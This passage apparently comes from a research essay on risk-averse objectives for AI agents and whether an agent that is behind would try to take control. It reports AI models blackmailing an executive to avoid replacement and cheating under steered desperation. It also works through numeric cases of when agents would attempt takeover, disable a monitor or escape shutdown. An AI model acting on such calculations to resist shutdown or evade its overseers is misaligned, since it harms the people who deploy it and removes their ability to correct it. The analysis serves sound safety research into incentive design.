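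A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gives stronger evidence that choosing again after a loss matters. The model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it picked one stake of up to $70 and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could pick a new stake each round under the same limit. Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to loss-chasing, but the model also played for longer when it could change its stake, about 16 rounds, whereas with a fixed stake it usually stopped after its first loss. In a game that loses money on average, playing longer makes bankruptcy more likely even if the bets don't grow.

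Ignorance of the odds explains some of the betting, but not all of it. Only a quarter of the prompts in the main experiment gave both the chance of winning and the payout. In another test, three of the models always received both figures, and they still went bankrupt 7 to 45 percentage points more often when they could choose any bet up to a limit than when they had to bet the limit every time.

Setting goals also affected risk-taking. In a second game, the models could leave with their money or choose among three gambles that lose money on average but have different spreads. Asking a model to set its own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to about 36%. It also made the models choose the gamble with the widest spread more often, although that gamble's average loss was no smaller than that of the gamble with the narrowest spread. This looks more like real risk-seeking than the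 slot-machine results do, and it fits the earlier argument that a target can make bad bets attractive. However, the models often raised their targets during play, so they weren't simply maximising the chance of reaching a fixed amount.

Nobody trained these models to maximise CVaR, so their behaviour doesn't confirm the CVaR mechanism. A static CVaR agent that knew the slot machine's odds would never start playing. A loss floor doesn't explain the behaviour either, because the models could not bet more than they had and so bore every loss in full. The results show that risk-taking can increase after losses for other reasons.

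The models may have learned this pattern from human writing about gambling. Lee and colleagues tested for imitation by adding to the prompt an example of a player who kept raising the stakes, which increased bankruptcies in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. This is evidence against copying from the prompt, but it doesn't rule out habits learned in training. Telling the models to maximise expected value reduced the gap between free and fixed betting in every model tested this way, so the behaviour depends partly on how a model interprets its task.

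Lee and colleagues also changed the internal signals of Llama and Gemma directly. For each model, they took the difference between its internal state when it bet boldly for its current balance and its state when it bet cautiously. Adding this difference to the model's state made it bet a larger share of its money, and removing it made the share smaller. In Gemma, removing the signal that tracks the balance also raised the bets, which suggests that this signal normally lowers them.

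### Threats and repeated failure

A model can also be in a bad position without having lost any money. In 2025, Anthropic placed models in a simulated company where they read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace them with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic researchers reported in 2026 that strengthening an internal representation of desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it more likely to blackmail someone and to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly.

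Such experiments show that threats and failure can lead models to break rules, but they don't measure attitudes to risk. A model that resorts to blackmail might be taking a desperate gamble, or it might be choosing the option it rates most likely to work. To tell these apart, researchers would need to vary the chance of success and the penalty for getting caught while keeping the threat the same.

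## Whether an agent that is behind will try to take control

An agent can try to take control in two ways. It can make a risky attempt that ends badly if it fails, as when an AI tries to copy itself to computers outside its developers' reach. Or it can accept a known loss to remove a threat, for example by giving up part of its reward to switch off a monitor. An objective that discourages one approach may encourage the other.

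### A risky attempt

Suppose 90% of episodes return 10. In the other 10%, a setback leaves the agent with a return of 0, which it can either accept or try to improve by taking control. If the attempt succeeds, the return is 2. If it fails, the overseers step in and the return is −10. How likely does success have to be before the agent tries?

At α = 0.1, setbacks make up exactly the worst tenth of episodes, so a precommitted agent maximises the mean after a setback. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its mean payoff is 2p − 10(1 − p), or 12p − 10, so the agent tries if p is above 0.833. A re-evaluating agent considers the worst tenth of the attempt's possible outcomes. If the chance of failure, q, is below 10%, that tenth averages 2 − 120q, so the agent tries only if q is below one in 60, which means p above 0.983. The nested agent does the same calculation, because this is its last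 decision. An agent with exponential utility and a = 0.1 tries if p is above about 0.905.

The table gives the lowest acceptable chance of success in this basic case and in four variations, each of which changes one feature:

| Case | Precommitted | Re-evaluating or nested | Exponential, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.833 | 0.983 | 0.905 |
| Setbacks in 20% of episodes | 0.917 | 0.983 | 0.905 |
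| Loss floor at −1 | 0.333 | 0.933 | 0.367 |
| Failure returns −100 | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.99999 |
| Success returns 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.901 | 0.632 |

In the basic case, the precommitted agent accepts the same odds as a risk-neutral one, so it isn't risk-seeking. The choice of CVaR objective affects the decision only when the chance of success is between 83.3% and 98.3%. At 90%, the precommitted agent makes the attempt and the other CVaR agents don't. At 80% none of them tries, and at 99% they all do. The attempt at 90% is a good bet for the agent, with a mean payoff of 0.8, but the people who deployed the agent may consider success worse than failure.

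If setbacks happen in 20% of episodes, the precommitted agent keeps some of its caution, as in the two-stage tree. A loss floor at −1 lowers the chance of success it requires to one in three, and the exponential agent's required chance falls almost as far. An agent that cares only about reaching a return of 2 will try to take control with any chance of success, however small.

When failure means a loss of 100, the exponential agent becomes the most cautious. It tolerates a failure rate of only about one in 120,000, because exponential utility gives large losses far more weight than CVaR does.

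The last row is the most relevant to a takeover, because the prize may be enormous. A risk-neutral agent would try for 1,000 with a 1% chance of success. The precommitted agent requires 50%, because 10 is enough to reach its threshold and the surplus adds nothing to its objective. So a static CVaR agent that is behind is risk-neutral only about prizes that don't take it past its threshold, and a very large prize tempts it much less than it would tempt a risk-neutral agent.

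The precommitted agent has a different weakness when it is ahead. If an attempt at control is too unlikely to succeed, the agent plans to accept 0 after a setback, and its threshold is 0. In the other 90% of episodes it has 10. Risking all 10 can't take it below its threshold, so CVaR is 0 whether it accepts or refuses the bet. Its objective therefore gives it no reason to refuse an attempt at control on those terms, even one with no chance of success. If it breaks ties by choosing the highest mean, as Rigter and colleagues proposed, it requires the usual 0.833 probability of success.

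### Removing a hazard at a known price

In the second example, the danger takes three steps to unfold. Each step has a 10% chance of a mishap, and three mishaps in a row cost the agent 100. For an AI, these might be a flagged answer, a failed audit and a decision to shut it down. The agent can pay to remove the danger for certain. The table shows the most it would pay at each stage, if that were its only opportunity:

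| Agent | Before any mishap | After one | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Precommitted, α = 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Re-evaluating, α = 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Nested, α = 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Exponential, a = 0.1 | 31 | 54 | 77 |
| Exponential, a = 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 16 |

At the start, the chance of losing 100 is 0.1%. The precommitted agent gives this loss ten times its normal weight because it averages over the worst tenth of episodes. The first mishap has a probability of 10%, and the episodes that include it make up that whole worst tenth. After the mishap, the agent therefore gives the loss only its normal weight, and would give up no more to remove the danger than it would have at the start, even though the danger is now ten times as likely.

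The re-evaluating agent weights the loss at ten times its current probability at every stage, so it will pay more for certainty after each mishap. The nested agent would pay the full 100 from the start because the danger comes in three steps. If the same 0.1% risk came in a single step, all three CVaR agents would pay 1.

The price that the exponential agent would pay depends heavily on a. It rises with each mishap only because the danger has grown.

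An attempt to remove a hazard can fail. Suppose the agent can try to disable the monitor and loses nothing if it succeeds, but immediately loses 100 if it fails. Before any mishap, the precommitted, re-evaluating and exponential agents would accept a failure rate of up to 0.1%, which is the risk they already face. The nested agent would accept up to 10%. At a failure rate of 5%, it values the attempt at −50 and doing nothing at −100, so it makes the attempt and raises the probability of the loss from 0.1% to 5%. An agent that has lost nothing can therefore gamble on taking control because it is extremely cautious.

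### What the agent expects if it does nothing

Both examples assume the agent has a way to take control and that failure would leave it worse off. The first also assumes the agent is safe if it does nothing. In an essay from the 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's best way of going rogue with its best alternative. The result depends on how much the AI values the power it might gain, how much it dislikes the actions needed to gain it, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how good the alternative is. An AI's attitude to risk affects how it combines these factors, but it can't make up for a terrible alternative.

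To see how much the alternative matters, suppose that after the setback in the first example, the overseers may shut the agent down even if it does nothing. Shutdown returns −10, the same as a failed attempt. The lowest acceptable chances of success are then:

| Chance of shutdown if it does nothing | Precommitted | Re-evaluating or nested | Exponential, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.833 | 0.983 | 0.905 |
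| 5% | 0.792 | 0.942 | 0.859 |
| 10% | 0.750 | any | 0.814 |
| 50% | 0.417 | any | 0.452 |
| 100% | any | any | any |

If shutdown is certain, an attempt can't make things worse, so no agent has a reason to refuse. The re-evaluating agent loses its reason to refuse at a much lower chance of shutdown. With a 10% chance, the worst tenth of outcomes from doing nothing consists entirely of shutdowns, so the agent values doing nothing at −10. No attempt can score lower than that. The agent is therefore indifferent between doing nothing and an attempt with up to a 90% chance of success, and it prefers any attempt with a higher chance. Its extreme caution disappears once the chance of shutdown reaches α, unless it has a sensible way of breaking ties.

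A setback can make a precommitted agent less averse to risk. It may also prompt the overseers to consider shutting the agent down, which lowers the value of doing nothing for the agent.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a similar choice over a long period. A risk-neutral agent earns the same reward at every step but may be shut down at any of them. It can also give up some reward once to escape human control permanently. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, cooperating is worth about 50 steps of reward and escaping is worth 99, before subtracting the reward given up to escape. The agent would therefore give up to almost 49 steps of reward to escape.

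In this model, attempts to escape never fail. If instead a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing, and trying has no other downside, the agent needs about a 51% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. Raising the chance of shutdown to 10% per step lowers that threshold to about 9%. Overseers who respond to a suspected threat by making shutdown more likely may therefore make an attempt more attractive. Saklakov argues that if the agent loses nothing by trying, there is no stable peace, because overseers who understand its incentives will want to shut it down first.

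An AI might see waiting as dangerous because of rival AIs as well as its overseers. If it expects a rival to seize power soon, it may see cooperating with its developers as riskier than trying to take control, however averse to risk it is.

At the other extreme, an AI may be almost certain to succeed. In the earlier *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith points out that classic arguments about AI takeover rely heavily on this assumption. If takeover is easy, the AI hardly needs to consider how bad failure would be, so its attitude to risk stops mattering. If success is less certain, the trade-offs become more complicated, and even an imprecise aversion to lying or harming people might stop an attempt. A reader replied that the usual worry is whether developers will manage to instil such motivations the first time they build an AI that both wants to take over and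 is likely to succeed, not whether they can do so in principle.

### Giving the agent something to lose

If an agent has little to lose, its overseers can try to improve what it gets by cooperating. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagines an AI confined to a box. If it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. Its overseers promise it a modest reward if it cooperates. A sufficiently risk-averse AI will cooperate if it thinks they are more likely to keep their promise than it is to escape successfully.

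Thornley and MacAskill's proposal for Forethought calculates how much people would have to offer in this bargain. It considers an AI that has a 50% chance of taking over successfully and gets nothing if it fails. If the AI is risk-neutral, people would have to offer it more than half the universe, even if it trusted them completely. An AI with exponential utility and a = 0.01 per dollar would cooperate for about $394, even if it thought it had only a 51% chance of receiving the money. Spread over time, this is about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year.

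The same remedy works in the first example. If the agent receives 1 instead of 0 for not attempting to take control, the probability of success it requires rises from 0.833 to 0.917 for the precommitted agent, from 0.905 to 0.955 for the exponential agent, and from 0.983 to 0.992 for the re-evaluating agent. If the agent receives 2, it has nothing to gain from the attempt.

When the prize is much larger, the payment needed to secure cooperation depends on the agent's objective. A precommitted CVaR agent that needs another $100 to reach its threshold would cooperate for about $98 under Thornley and MacAskill's odds, because gains beyond the $100 add nothing to its objective. A re-evaluating agent at α = 0.1 would be indifferent between cooperating and rebelling, whatever the payment, because the worst tenth of outcomes is $0 either way. If the promise of payment were more than 90% reliable,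 any positive amount would be enough to make this agent cooperate, as long as a takeover had at most a 90% chance of success.

If a takeover has a 91% chance of success, however, the re-evaluating agent values it at a tenth of the prize, and even a guaranteed payment would have to be that large for the agent to cooperate. An exponential agent with the same chance of success would cooperate for about $242 if it were 99.9% sure of being paid. This is a strong argument for exponential utility, because under CVaR, once success is likely enough, the value of a takeover grows without limit as the prize grows.

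Thornley and MacAskill address the worry that an AI could use its payments to rebel by comparing the payments to expensive wine that a dictator gives to generals. The generals already command troops, so the wine hardly increases their ability to stage a coup, but it may make them less willing to try.

AIs may also not believe the promise. Salamon notes that people could break the deal or society might become too unstable to honour it, but that small promises are easier to trust. Thornley and MacAskill recommend that companies actually pay AIs during training and deployment to build a track record. They concede that the bargain fails if an AI is more confident of winning than of being paid, but hope that earlier, weaker AIs would cooperate and help make later ones safe.

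These payments are real money or computing power, whereas most research on CVaR applies the objective to a reward signal. Thornley and MacAskill warn that an AI might be risk-averse about points that its developers control but also care about something else. If it valued every extra paperclip equally, for example, it could still gamble on taking over the world to make more of them. A designer who trains an agent to be cautious about reward therefore can't assume that it will avoid risky attempts to gain power.

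### Taking over in order to be safe

A very risk-averse AI might want control precisely because control would make it safer. Thornley and MacAskill discuss two versions of this objection.

In the first case, the AI wants to prevent a catastrophe. For example, it might face a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would cost it the equivalent of $2,000. A successful takeover would prevent the catastrophe, and a takeover has a 50% chance of success, so rebelling reduces the risk to 10%. Cooperating leaves the risk at 20% but gives the AI a 51% chance of receiving $394, which it can use to offset part of the harm. If it cooperates, the chance of a catastrophe with no payment is therefore 9.8%.

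The AI with exponential utility prefers to cooperate. At a = 0.01, a payment of $394 reduces the weight of a catastrophe to about one fiftieth, even though it covers less than a fifth of the loss. The 10.2% chance of a partly offset catastrophe therefore adds about as much as a 0.2% chance of the full one. Overall, the AI treats cooperating as equivalent to a risk of just under 10% of the full catastrophe, which is slightly better than rebelling.

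The margin is tiny in this example, though a larger payment would widen it. The argument also requires the AI to receive and spend the money in the situations where the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe destroyed the company that owed the payment, or made money useless, the argument would fail.

The reply doesn't apply to CVaR in general. A re-evaluating agent at α = 0.2 values a $394 reduction in a $2,000 loss at only $394. It values rebelling at −1,000 and cooperating at about −1,800, so it rebels.

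In the second version, the AI wants to reduce uncertainty. If it cares about the number of paperclips in the world, that number depends on what people do, which it can't predict. Its own small actions might change who meets whom, which children are born and what companies they found. A successful takeover would remove much of this uncertainty, while cooperation or a failed rebellion would not.

In Thornley and MacAskill's example, a successful takeover yields 1,000 paperclips, and the AI needs a payment worth about 393 paperclips to cooperate. They calculate that adding independent uncertainty to every outcome except a successful takeover raises this payment by at most 0.23 paperclips, however large the uncertainty is. Great uncertainty makes all the outcomes exposed to it worse by the same factor, including a failed rebellion. The AI then mainly wants to avoid being exposed without payment,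 and the chance of that is 49% if it cooperates and 50% if it rebels.

Critics reply that people are more than a source of random noise, because as long as they remain in charge, they might shut the AI down, change its goals or stop paying it. A 1% risk each year adds up to about 63% over a century, so an AI that doesn't discount the future much might prefer a single attempt to take control, even with a 50% chance of failure.

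Defenders of the proposal answer that an exponential AI with a = 0.01 gains almost no utility from money beyond its next few hundred dollars. If it receives $10 a day, it will earn $400 within six weeks, and the risk of losing its income in that time is small. But the AI may also have savings. The prospect of losing $5,000 it already has outweighs anything it could hope to gain, so it will choose whichever course makes that loss least likely. Letting AIs spend their payments promptly would reduce the problem, because overseers can't take back what an AI has already spent.

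The same fear of heavy losses could make an AI vulnerable to threats. A hostile group might threaten it with a disaster unless it helped them seize power. Its developers have some advantages over the group, since they can observe the AI more closely and reward it for reporting the threat. The AI might also suspect that the threat was a test. Thornley and MacAskill use similar arguments against the worry that outsiders could bribe an AI. If the AI thinks its developers are more likely to pay, an outsider can't compensate by offering more.

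In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a reader objected that risk aversion might remove useful warning shots, because if AIs rebel only when they are almost sure to win, people may get no warning until it is too late. MacAskill replied that an AI could reveal compelling evidence of its misaligned goals in exchange for payment, which would give a similar warning without the damage. Other critics doubt that governments and the public would take such evidence as seriously as a failed takeover. They are probably right, but relying on takeover attempts for evidence means accepting the risk that one succeeds.

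### What a designer can change

Hiding the accumulated reward from the agent would not reduce risk-taking after losses in the first example. The opportunity to take control arises there only after a setback, so the agent knows its position anyway. If the same opportunity instead arose in every episode and nothing revealed whether there had been a setback, an agent trained for static CVaR would have to follow one rule for all episodes. Its requirement would rise from 0.833 to 0.933, because attempts would also put the good episodes at risk. But a capable agent may still infer how it is doing from other clues, such as the tone of a user's messages.

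Resetting the objective is more thorough. If the agent calculates CVaR afresh after a setback, its requirement rises to 0.983, but it also becomes indifferent to failure when shutdown is likely enough. As in the two-stage tree, the agent has a reason to bind itself in advance, and with a 90% chance of success it would give up as much as 0.8 at the start to prevent the reset. A designer who wants this protection should build it in from the beginning rather than impose it on an agent that already has a fixed threshold.

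Short episodes help in a different way. Carlsmith points out that an AI has to care about consequences far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. If it has ten minutes to finish a coding task, breaking into other computers may take too long. In Saklakov's model, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step wouldn't escape even if escaping carried no penalty, because escaping takes one step and the later benefits are too small to make up for losing that step.

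Many useful tasks take a long time, however, such as helping a company grow over five years. An agent may also find ways around a short horizon. Salamon suggests that an AI that cares only about its reward in the next second might tamper with the clock. A short episode can also make a loss floor more tempting, as in the work of Jarne Ornia and colleagues.

Avoiding loss floors looks like the most clearly worthwhile change. In the first example, a floor lowers every agent's requirement. Penalties that keep growing with the harm done would help, but they can't remove every floor. Once overseers have shut an AI down, they can't penalise it further, so an AI that expects shutdown for a minor offence has little reason to avoid a major one. Milder responses to minor offences and payments for good behaviour both leave the AI with something to lose.

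Pass-or-fail rewards can create a similar problem. Thornley and MacAskill note that if an episode has only two possible returns, the best policy is to maximise the chance of the higher one, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. If an agent is about to fail such a task, its reward gives it no reason to refuse a desperate attempt, unless getting caught earns a lower return than failing. Changing from static CVaR to nested CVaR or exponential utility wouldn't fix this, so the designer has to add a third, lower return for misconduct.

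Finally, a designer can choose the objective based on whether a risky attempt at control or the disabling of monitors is the greater danger. If the agent's only route to control is a risky attempt, a precommitted CVaR objective is a poor choice, since setbacks make the agent accept odds it would otherwise refuse. In the basic example, an agent with nested CVaR requires much better odds. But if the agent can easily and reliably disable its monitors, a precommitted objective is safer. Nested CVaR may then be the worst option, because the agent would give up almost anything to avoid a danger that takes several steps to unfold.

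Exponential utility is a reasonable compromise if the designer chooses the risk-aversion coefficient a carefully. At a = 0.1, the agent would give up 31 to remove the hazard before anything had gone wrong. At a = 0.01, it would give up only 0.17, but in the first example it would try to take control if its chance of success were at least about 0.84, which is almost as low as the precommitted agent's threshold.
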